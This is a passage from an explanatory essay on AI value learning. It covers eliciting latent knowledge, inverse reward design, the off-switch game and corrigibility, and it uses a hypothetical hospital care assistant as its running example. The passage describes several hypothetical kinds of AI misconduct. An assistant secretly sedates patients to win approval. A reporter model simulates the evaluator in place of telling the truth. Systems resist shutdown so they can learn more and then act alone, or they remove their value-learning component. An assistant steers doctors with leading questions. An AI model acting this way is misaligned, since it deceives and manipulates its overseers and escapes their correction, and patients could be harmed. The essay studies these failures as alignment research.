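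## What can asking people not settle?

Suppose the care assistant adds a fourth rule to its list, "choose whatever the person I ask would tell me to choose". When the assistant asks a nurse whether to treat or sedate a patient, this rule predicts her answer by definition. Asking about cases where rules differ works because some answers contradict some of the rules, but no answer can contradict the fourth rule.

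The rule "maximise welfare" predicts the nurse's answer when she knows the patient's condition, but not when the patient's cheerful comments mislead her. The answer-predicting rule predicts her answer in both cases. Each question therefore either leaves the odds between the two rules unchanged or shifts them towards the answer-predicting rule, which is the wrong one. Wentworth made the same objection to collecting more labels.

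An assistant that adopted the answer-predicting rule would sedate patients whenever the nurse was unlikely to find out that they were getting sicker.

### Two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, studies this rival using questions about plain facts instead of values. Its hypothetical example is an AI system that runs the defences of a vault holding a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. On camera, a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake looks as good as one that stops a thief.

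The predictor must represent the swap somewhere, or it could not predict the footage so well. The designers therefore attach a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

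Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Their answers match in every training case because people are right in all of them. They differ when a plan fools everyone who sees the footage, which is when people need the reporter. If people made even one mistake in the training data, the human simulator would fit the data better.

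A direct translator would be a great help in the hospital, even without information about what patients value. If it reported that the sedated patient was getting sicker, the nurse would no longer ask for the sedative.

### Attempts to separate them

Christiano and his co-authors treat the problem as a game. One player proposes a way of training the reporter, and the other tries to describe a plausible case in which that training would produce a human simulator. One such case defeats the proposal, even if it is unlikely. The game shows which methods lack a guarantee, but it gives little evidence of how often they would fail in practice.

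Some proposals try to improve the data, for example by having a trusted person operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera, and then label the footage truthfully. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. But a reporter that imitated an extremely thorough observer, who checks all hundred software weaknesses a human operator might have used, would get them right and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

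AI assistants could teach people that physics first, so that they could label such attacks correctly. But training a network to predict may be a more efficient way to gain knowledge than any process of explaining it to people, in which case human understanding would always lag behind. People might then adopt the best predictive model without waiting to understand how anyone would have discovered it. That model, however, may have no concept of "diamond" or "thief", and people would not know how to use it to label anything except the footage.

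Other proposals leave the data alone and penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have.

| What the designers penalise | Why this might favour the direct translator | How a human simulator could still do better |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and people's, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | A bigger predictor needs a longer dictionary, but the model of human reasoning stays the same size |
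| Computing time | The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Human reasoning about the training cases may be cheap to imitate |
| Use of the predictor's last results | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it produces the footage, which the simulator needs | If a thief fixes the camera before deciding whether to steal, what people will believe is clear before the truth is |
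| Working with many different predictors | The simulator reads only the footage, so it would work with almost any predictor | It can check which predictor it is attached to, and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistency between cases | The simulator may report tampering in one case and miss it in a nearly identical one | It can work out which set of answers will look consistent to people |

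Some of these counterexamples are weaker than others. Paul Christiano and colleagues see more hope of overcoming the one about computing time than the earlier ones, because a clever choice of training cases might make imitation require a lot of computation. They also call their argument about consistency far from watertight. Christiano put the chance that a method could work even in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

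The center then offered prizes for new proposals, some of which tried to expose the human simulator by testing the reporter on other tasks that involve predicting people. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, training could produce a scrambled simulator that does badly on those tasks. Unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so doing badly would not show that the reporter was a translator.

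A recent theorem explains why behaviour alone is not enough. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe training with causal influence diagrams, whose arrows show which variables affect which others, what an agent can observe, and what its reward depends on. In their example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Nobody has measured the sunshine. The AI may be able to guess it well, because sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have nothing to check the guess against, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to reward.

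Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it would choose the best policy under any change in its environment. They prove that a training method which does not favour one robustly capable agent over another may produce one that simulates the evaluation, even if every evaluation during training is correct. No method that gives feedback on behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent.

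The theorem rules out certainty, but it does not show that a dishonest agent is likely, and a learner's inductive bias might strongly favour the honest one. It also leaves room for methods that look inside the system, as several of the penalties in the table do. And people can sometimes find a way to check a hidden fact. Astronomers had only inferred that Neptune existed until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846, and a blood test can reveal a patient's infection. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

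*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method in which each training example includes a description of the evaluator's weaknesses. After training, the prompt describes an evaluator with no weaknesses. In one experiment, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and the prompt indicated its size. When the prompt gave *s* as zero after training, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. The results depended heavily on chance, as six of the nine training runs learned to respond strongly to the description and the other three stayed sycophantic.

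In another experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without the labels. It had scored 82.0% before it saw any slanted articles, so the labels prevented only part of the drop. The grader was another AI model, closely related to the one that wrote the articles.

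The addition experiment is easier than the vault because the model was often rewarded for contradicting the user. Whenever *s* was below 1, the truth earned more than agreement. Nobody can give such rewards for facts that no evaluator can check. A model told to expect a perfect evaluator might also keep simulating an evaluator, only a better one. That would still be useful if the model knew what a better evaluator would notice, and Harris and colleagues cite some evidence that models know this. In earlier studies, a model's internal activity could indicate whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading.

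### Answers about unfamiliar cases

The nurse who asked for the sedative lacked information. People can also answer badly when they have all the facts, because the case is unlike any they have met. Steiner raised this objection with the reader who had proposed finding disagreements and asking people about them. He did not trust people to tell a powerful system what to do with the distant future. He pointed out that distribution shift affects human judgement too, and that people sometimes say very foolish things about remote situations to protect their self-image. Comparing two complicated options is also hard.

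Active querying can make this worse. As a system settles the easy questions, the ones left are increasingly those that people find hard, and it may give their answers too much weight. Suppose its model uses an error rate of 10%, but people err 40% of the time on a hard question. Three independent answers in favour of one rule should shift the odds by a factor of (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4, but the system shifts them by (0.9/0.1)³, or 729. Even with the correct error rate, each answer would provide only about 0.03 bits of information, so it would take about 18 answers to match one answer to a question with a 10% error rate. Extra answers don't help if everyone makes the same mistake.

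The reader thought this was the old problem of generalisation. They had in mind an essay about how moral theories that agree on everyday cases disagree on extreme ones. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all agree that one should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, one theory recommends filling the universe with drugged, blissful rats, and another recommends singing hymns forever inside giant jewelled cubes. Each theory is like a curve drawn through the same everyday judgements, and people who judge an extreme case are extending a curve, just as the learner is. The reader thought people's main difficulty was having too little time to reflect on what they valued. They added that if no human can be trusted with such decisions, there is no hope anyway, because humans will build the system.

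Steiner replied that "generalisation" covers several tasks. One is to predict answers to more moral questions of a familiar kind. Another is to predict answers in new situations, as when a program that has learned to write 0 to 20 in binary is asked for 33. A third is to give better answers than the people who supplied the examples. Progress on the first task doesn't guarantee progress on the others, and Steiner would consider a system a failure if it did exactly what a person would tell it to do. He wanted the system to model people, including how they go wrong, and to treat their preferences as part of that model. The reader accepted the distinction but expected active learning to get a system from the second task to the third.

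The main disagreement is about whether a system can learn what people would say on reflection from what they say now. Designers can partly test this. They could ask nurses for a quick answer about a case, give them a week to read about it and talk to the patient, and see whether the system predicted how their answers would change. No similar test exists for what people would think after a century of reflection.

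Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to use that century of reflection without predicting it in one step. Someone who cannot judge the distant future may still be able to judge the next 24 hours, and may know whom they would trust to decide after that. Usually this will be their own slightly older self, who then chooses the next person to trust, and so on. After many steps, the people in the chain may understand questions that today's people cannot. The AI system would only have to answer factual questions, such as whether a candidate is healthy and is who they seem to be. The care assistant, for example, would have to answer "Will this patient be well enough next month to decide for herself?" instead of "What is a good life for this patient?"

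This depends on a truthful reporter and on people growing wiser without the system steering them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that human reflection could go badly wrong in many ways that look fine at every step. If it did, more time would produce more confident answers but not better ones.

### When the intended rule is not on the list

All the methods for choosing questions start from a set of hypotheses. Suppose the care assistant's designers want it to do what a well-informed patient would choose, but its set contains only welfare, stated satisfaction and approval. It asks 100 questions, and people answer every one correctly. Welfare matches 80 of the answers, because informed patients usually choose what is good for them. Satisfaction matches 60 and approval 55.

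If the assistant assumes that people err 10% of the time, it ends up favouring welfare over satisfaction by

9⁸⁰⁻⁶⁰ = 9²⁰,

which is more than ten billion billion to one. By then it has almost nothing to gain from another question, so it stops asking. Its confidence is correct as a comparison between welfare and satisfaction, but neither is the intended rule. Further questions of the same kind would only increase the odds.

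The 20 mismatches are a warning. If welfare were right and people erred 10% of the time, there would be about 10 mismatches on average, and the chance of 20 or more would be only about 1 in 500. A system can therefore check how well its best hypothesis fits the answers, in addition to how far it leads its rivals. But many learners estimate the error rate from the answers themselves. Such a learner would estimate that people err 20% of the time, so 20 mismatches would no longer look unusual. It would still favour welfare by 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one.

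Repeating the questions would help distinguish random slips from a rule that the assistant lacks. If the 20 mismatches were random slips at a rate of 20%, only about four of the answers would contradict welfare a second time. If people were following a missing rule, all 20 would. But people might also be making the same mistake consistently, so repetition can't show that there is a rule, or what it is. Someone would have to look at the 20 cases and notice, for example, that the patient had refused treatment in all of them.

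Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis helps less than one might expect. If it gives every answer a 50% chance, it becomes more probable than the welfare account only when that account matches fewer than about 73% of the answers.

Sometimes all of the assistant's rules miss the same thing, so they don't disagree. Suppose a transfusion would save an unconscious patient's life, but she carries a card refusing blood transfusions. Nobody would tell her about the transfusion, so she would say she was satisfied, and the supervisor, who has not seen the card, would approve. All three of the assistant's rules favour the transfusion, so an assistant that asks only when its rules disagree will give it without asking. Adding some random questions might reveal such a case, but if one case in 200 is like this, 100 random questions have only a 39% chance of including one.

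An open question such as "What else should I consider?" lets a nurse mention consent, even though no rule on the list refers to it. A system trained on human writing could also suggest consent without being told, since people have written a great deal about it. Neither method can identify a distinction that nobody has drawn yet.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that AI systems will create such distinctions by changing the world they work in. Designers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" now has two meanings, and the training examples don't indicate which one the designers wanted. Consent can become ambiguous in the same way. A patient may explicitly agree to everything an assistant suggests,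 but only because the assistant has spent months building up her trust. Spizzirri thinks retraining will not solve the transparency problem, because the people rating the explanations can't tell which ones reflect the system's actual reasoning. Even with regular updates, the system would keep falling behind, because its own work keeps changing what it is supposed to match.

He is right that ratings of explanations can't separate the two kinds of transparency. But he can describe both splits himself, so people sometimes notice a new distinction and can add it to the list. The danger is greatest when a system acts on a large scale before anyone has noticed the distinction.

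### When there may be no right answer

Steiner's patient, who wants to stay healthy, may never have thought about mechanical organs. If a surgeon offers her one, she will give some answer, but that doesn't show that her values already contained it. She might have answered differently if the surgeon had first shown her photographs of the device or introduced her to a happy recipient. In that case, by asking, the system would be helping to create an extension of her values rather than discovering which one was right.

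Some writers on value learning go further and deny that there is any fixed set of human values to learn. The values people act on seem to change with small details of the situation. Most people think it is fine to leave a party early, but not if it is their sister's bachelorette party. Nobody can list all such exceptions in advance, yet people still manage to behave acceptably. On this view, a system should learn how people settle on an answer, because there is no complete list of answers to learn.

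Another argument is that data can't reveal the right answer, even if there is one. David Hume observed that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do, and Spizzirri applies this to training data. Someone who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment, a passing whim or a wish to fit in. They may also have misunderstood the options, or be trying to influence what the system does later. The recorded choice is the same in every case. Asking "What ought I to do?" doesn't solve the problem, because the reply is just another fact about what someone said. Spizzirri adds that even if objective moral facts exist, designers couldn't check whether a system had found them.

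Designers can close the gap by adding a premise, such as "do what this patient would endorse after careful thought". Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions are premises of this kind. Spizzirri objects that such premises only move the problem, since no data can justify them. That is true, but human advisers also rely on premises that data can't justify. A doctor who respects an informed refusal doesn't derive that duty from a survey of patients. So designers can accept Hume's point and still learn values from people, as long as they choose the premise openly and defend it by moral argument. Spizzirri himself claims only that these methods have a limit, and grants that they have great practical value within it.

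Disagreement between people adds to the difficulty. In experiments, crowd workers' conflicting answers may have erased the advantage of active learners, and collecting more answers would not resolve a real conflict. Majority votes and averages produce a single answer, but they can override minorities. Adding up everyone's happiness requires a common unit, and Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, who study the foundations of utilitarianism, argue that none exists. If Bob says that the last cookie would give him 3.5 units of happiness and Alice says it would give her 1, Alice may still want it more, because her units may be larger. If Alice gets the cookie, Narens and Skyrms think, she and Bob have settled on a convention that could have been different. Even one person's values may lack a common measure. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that liberty, equality and mercy could conflict with no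 scale on which to weigh them. A system can keep several objectives separate while it learns, but as Spizzirri points out, it must choose between them when it acts.

Perhaps a system can leave some of these questions open. Christiano and his co-authors want truthful answers only to questions that would have a clear answer for someone who knew what was happening. In their view, if it is no longer clear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong. They also show how to replace some unclear questions with clear ones. If someone replaces every piece of a chair within a minute, people may argue about whether it is still the same chair, but it is plainly false that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The care assistant's designers could likewise ask whether a sedated patient says she is comfortable because of the sedative, which has a clear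 answer even if there may be none to whether she is "really" content.

Critics of this approach doubt that a system could recognise unclear cases without already knowing people's values. One of their examples is a surgical robot that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks normal, but the dog can't digest any food on earth and starves. The same operation wouldn't harm a diamond. The dog is no longer "healthy" but the diamond is still "in the vault", and this difference depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds rather than on the geometry.

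A participant in that discussion replied that the system need not classify every strange case correctly. It can answer "yes" only in clear cases and choose among the plans that get that answer. It then doesn't have to judge mirror-image surgery, because ordinary surgery is available. But a mechanical heart may be the only option for a patient whose own heart is failing. If the system leaves open whether she would want it, she dies, just as she would if it decided she wouldn't.

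## How should a system act while several hypotheses remain open?

The care assistant can't always wait until its designers' intent is clear. Leaving the question open was as bad for the patient with the failing heart as a wrong answer. So the assistant needs a rule for acting while its designers could still have meant welfare, stated satisfaction or approval.

Suppose the seriously ill patient can't have the unpleasant treatment until morning, and nobody will read the drug chart tonight. The assistant can give the sedative, which is worth −100 if welfare is what matters and +10 if satisfaction or approval is. It can take a cautious option, such as giving a mild painkiller and checking every hour, which is worth +2 on every hypothesis. Or it can wake a doctor and ask which hypothesis is right, which subtracts 1 from the value of what it does next. If the doctor says "welfare", the assistant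 takes the cautious option. Otherwise it gives the sedative. Assume for now that the doctor is always right.

| Option | Value if welfare is right | Value otherwise | Average if welfare has a 10% chance | Average if welfare has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the sedative | −100 | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Act cautiously | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask, then act | 1 | 9 | 8.2 | 8.6 |

An assistant that acts on its most likely hypothesis gives the sedative in both cases, because the welfare hypothesis is never the most likely. It ignores how much it would lose by being wrong.

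Maximising the average over hypotheses does take account of that. If the assistant can't ask, this rule favours caution when the welfare hypothesis has a 10% chance of being right and the sedative when it has a 5% chance. The switch happens at about 7.3%, so the patient's treatment depends on a fairly small difference in a probability that comes mostly from the learner's inductive bias.

Maximising the worst case favours caution at both probabilities, and would do so even if "welfare" had a one-in-a-million chance of being correct. It also favours caution over asking, since asking is worth only 1 if the answer is "welfare".

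Asking has the highest average whenever the chance of welfare is between about 1% and 87.5%. Below 1%, the answer is so unlikely to change the assistant's decision that it isn't worth waking the doctor. The average for asking also depends on how reliable the doctor is. When the chance of welfare is 10%, a 10% error rate lowers that average from 8.2 to about 6.5. A 40% error rate lowers it to about 1.2, and the assistant would then do better to be cautious without asking.

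Doubling every number in one reward function doesn't change how that function ranks actions, but it does change the average across several functions. If the sedative were worth 20 and caution 4 under satisfaction and approval, the averages with welfare at 10% would be 8 for the sedative and 3.8 for caution, so the assistant would switch to the sedative. We can't tell from people's choices how many points of satisfaction equal one point of welfare when the two are rival hypotheses. Bob and Alice had the same trouble comparing their enjoyment of the cookie.

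### A stated reward as evidence

Designers who write a reward function by hand have particular situations in mind, and a system may meet others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the system should treat the stated reward as evidence only of what the designer wants in the situations they had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava because she doesn't expect any. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive through lava.

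Their method assumes that a designer tends to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(stated reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × *V*),

where *V* is the average true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. Since there was no lava in training, Alice's robot would have behaved the same whatever value she gave to lava. Her stated reward therefore tells the robot nothing about lava, and it knows that it doesn't know.

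If the care assistant's designers wrote "maximise approval" and tested it only on the three ordinary cases, an assistant using inverse reward design would conclude that they might have meant "maximise welfare".

To act on this uncertainty, the robot draws a sample of probable reward functions and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid. When the robot had a clear indicator for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided lava. In another version, two sensors that had agreed during training disagreed about some new cells, and the robot went to a target that both recognised. It also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw readings for each cell and no indicator for lava. It did worse when the stated reward relied on a classifier that sometimes mistook lava for the target. These were early results with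 simple rewards. The researchers also wrote the stated rewards themselves, so they didn't test how well the method handles the mistakes real designers make.

Adding a constant to all the rewards in one hypothesis also leaves that hypothesis's ranking of acts unchanged, but it can reverse the choice made by worst-case planning. If we add 100 to both acts under welfare in the care assistant's table and subtract 10 from both under the other hypotheses, the sedative is worth 0 on every hypothesis, while caution is worth 102 under welfare and −8 under the others. The worst-case rule now favours the sedative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured rewards against a reference point. They got the best results by using the average behaviour from training, probably because the test maps looked much like the training map, and they expected the right reference point to vary from case to case.

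Their robot also avoided good surprises, staying away from an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it stayed away from lava. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving this, and later work pursued the idea. Mindermann and colleagues built on inverse reward design with a system that asks users to compare whole reward functions. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method by He and Dragan in which the learner looks for an unusual environment where the stated reward fails, so that the designer can correct the reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the system combines these rewards by treating each as evidence. The care assistant's designers could write one rule for ordinary patients and another for sedated patients,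 though they would have to think of sedated patients first.

### Measuring what the ambiguity costs

Many methods for learning rewards end up with an arbitrary member of the feasible set and act as if it were the true reward. They don't estimate how badly this could turn out. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a way to calculate it. They describe a problem by the feedback people have given, which determines the feasible set, and by what the system will use the reward for. A loss *L*(*r*, *x*) measures how badly choice *x* would do at that use if *r* were the true reward. When the system has to choose actions, this is the difference between the best available result and the result of *x*. They recommend the choice that minimises

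the largest value of *L*(*r*, *x*) over all *r* in the feasible set.

The loss that remains is what they call the "uninformativeness" of the feedback.

If the care assistant can only sedate or be cautious, the sedative loses 102 under welfare, where caution is worth 2, and caution loses 8 under the other hypotheses, where the sedative is worth 10. Caution has the smaller maximum loss, so the uninformativeness is 8. If the assistant can also ask, asking loses only 1 under any hypothesis. A rule that minimises the worst loss therefore selects asking, although the rule that maximised the worst value did not. Adding a constant to a hypothesis's values doesn't affect this rule either, because the loss compares acts within a single hypothesis, but rescaling those values still does.

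Skalse and colleagues asked only whether all the reward functions in the feasible set lead to the same choice. Lazzati and Metelli point out that small differences may not matter. Suppose act A scores 1 and act B scores 0 under one hypothesis, while A scores 0.9 and B scores 1 under another. The best act depends on which hypothesis is true, but a system that chooses A loses at most 0.1.

Minimising the worst loss is hard in general, so their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles a narrower task. It estimates how strongly a person prefers one way of behaving to another. From recorded behaviour, it first estimates how often each way of behaving leads to each state. It then searches the feasible set for the reward that makes the preference as large as possible, *M*, and the one that makes it as small as possible, *m*. Its answer and the largest possible error are

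(*M* + *m*)/2 and (*M* − *m*)/2.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the algorithm's true error is at most the uninformativeness plus a small margin the designers choose. The data and computation the algorithm needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires that at least one reward function satisfies all the feedback with some room to spare.

In a simulated road example, Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and Rob-ReL has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the answer could still lie anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Rob-ReL was useful here mainly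 because it reported how uncertain the answer still was, since the range includes both negative and positive numbers and the feedback therefore didn't even determine which way Alice would rather steer.

The guarantee depends on the true reward being in the feasible set. Rob-ReL treats a comparison as a strict constraint, so if Alice misreads one question, her answer could exclude her real values. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the algorithm covers only some kinds of feedback and use. When the uninformativeness is too high, they recommend getting more feedback if possible and otherwise accepting a weaker guarantee.

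### Why a system might let people stop it

A system that maximises an average over reward functions behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average reward function, as long as it can't learn anything more. With welfare at 10% and no one to tell it more, the care assistant would act as if it were sure that the sedative was worth −1.

A system that is unsure what a person values can learn from whether the person switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot considering an act whose value to a person, *U*, is known to the person but not to the robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a rational person lets it continue when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of *U* with negative values replaced by 0,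 which can't be less than the value of acting at once or switching off.

Suppose a nurse knows what matters for the patient, and the assistant proposes the sedative.

| Chance that welfare is right | Sedate at once | Switch itself off | Wait for the nurse | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 9.89 | 0 | 9.99 | 0.1 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

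In this table, the assistant never does better by disabling the switch. It accepts being switched off without being programmed to, because the nurse's decision is evidence about what it is trying to achieve. A shutdown caused by a lightning strike would provide no evidence about the sedative.

The advantage shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident, and even a small chance of human error can then outweigh it. If the nurse makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, the assistant does better by bypassing her once welfare's probability falls below about 1.1%. People would sometimes want a system to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

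Designers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible, because it could no longer identify which acts were worth proposing. In simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more acts to choose from.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

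### When the reason runs out

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this possibility into a general objection. Suppose the care assistant runs a ward and sees the staff moving to shut it down. It concludes that its favourite hypothesis is wrong, which leaves two others equally likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compromise between them would be worth 4. The staff know which is right and would achieve 6 without the assistant, even though they work more slowly. Shutting down is better than compromising. But the assistant may also be able to avoid the shutdown, study the staff until it knows which hypothesis is right, and then run the ward itself for a value of 9. An assistant that maximises expected value would choose this third option, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now if it expects to learn enough later.

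If designers gave the assistant uncertainty that it could never resolve by observation, it would have no reason to defer to the staff, because observing their behaviour wouldn't reveal the right hypothesis. Once it had learned all it could, it would average over the remaining uncertainty and act like a system with a fixed goal.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute over assistance games between Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed the approach, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which objected to it. In its example, an AI intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI has a reason to ask humans about the colour because it is unsure which one they prefer. But if it is certain about making paperclips, human protests against them won't change its mind.

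*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can have this effect. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the general setting of the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what it is. In Carey's example, a safe act is worth 1 to a person. A risky act is worth 2 if she has one set of values and −50 if she has another, and the two sets are equally likely. There is also a 10% chance that the programmer has made a sign error, which makes the system treat the −50 as +54. A system with the error calculates that the risky act is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky act whatever she says. The harmful combination occurs in 5% of cases and produces an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the person could hope to gain in the rest.

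An off switch doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey. The person's command is evidence about her values, but shutting down looks no better to a system with the error under either possibility. The off-switch game theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes the system interprets her decision correctly.

Testing the system first may not reveal the error. In a proposal that Carey discusses, a system obeys people for a trial period and keeps obeying them afterwards if it has predicted their choices badly. He imagines a system that treats a good act and a bad one as the same act. It sees people choosing that act every time, so its predictions seem perfect. After the trial, the system makes the choice and always does the bad version.

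Defenders of value uncertainty reply that the objection matters only if the system ends up with the wrong values. If its hypotheses include the right one and it learns properly, it will eventually know what people want and may have good reasons to ignore a mistaken command, as in the case of the nurse who errs 10% of the time. Critics answer that people want an off switch in case the system has learned the wrong values. If designers could guarantee that it would learn the right ones, they would have little need for the switch. Uncertainty therefore can't replace a correct account of how human behaviour reflects values, though it may still help a system whose learning is far from complete. Some researchers hope that models of human error will improve as quickly as AI does, so that systems are always uncertain about the right things.

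Another approach is to make the system obey the shutdown switch regardless of its own judgment. If Carey's faulty system had to obey a shutdown command, the person could first tell it to take the safe act and then to shut down if it took the risky one, which would be worth 0.9 on average. But a system might avoid any situation where someone could press the switch. A large reward for shutting down could lead it to shut down even when it was working properly. A reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down removes that problem, but then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the system avoid it. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module whose code they can check thoroughly, and a system that has no reason to remove the module even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't describe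 one in full.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues more formally for keeping obedience separate. It proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class, in which the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own rewards. The paper instead proposes several reward functions in a strict order of priority, where a lower one matters only if the higher ones are tied. The care assistant would first compare its options by whether they leave the off switch working, and would consider patients only if there was a tie. No benefit to patients, however large, would justify disabling the switch. The designers would still have to specify what counts as disabling it, because an assistant that leaves the switch alone but talks the nurse out of pressing it might satisfy one reading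 of the rule and violate another.

### When learning looks like a loss

A system may resist correction long before it has learned all it can. Soares imagines one that gives high ratings to mechanical figures imitating happy people. It predicts that more training data will lower those ratings and that it will then build fewer figures, which is a worse outcome by its current ratings. If it can remove the part of its program that learns values, it may do so. Designers could try to protect that part, but Soares doubts that they could rely on this once the system was capable enough to understand and modify itself.

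This is consistent with the table at the beginning, where the care assistant gained from asking, because that assistant was unsure what matters. It expected the answer to help it find out, so asking was worth 8.2. An assistant that has adopted satisfaction as its goal values the sedative at 10. For this assistant, the only possible effect of asking is that its future self will stop sedating patients, which it counts as a loss of 8 each time.

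*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents that can influence which values they will come to have. Suppose the assistant rates each possible future by the values it will hold then. If the doctor says "welfare", it will earn 2 for acting cautiously, and if she says anything else, it will earn 10 for the sedative. A leading question that raises the chance of an answer other than "welfare" from 90% to 99% therefore raises its expected score from 8.2 to 8.92, after subtracting 1 for asking. An assistant gains nothing from leading the doctor if it treats which hypothesis is right as a fact its questions can't change, because an answer it pushed her into giving is weaker evidence.

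Soares describes the same incentive for a system that works out its goals from a model of its operators. The system could change the operators so that they want things that are easier to provide. Forbidding it to influence them wouldn't work, because every question it asks influences them a little.
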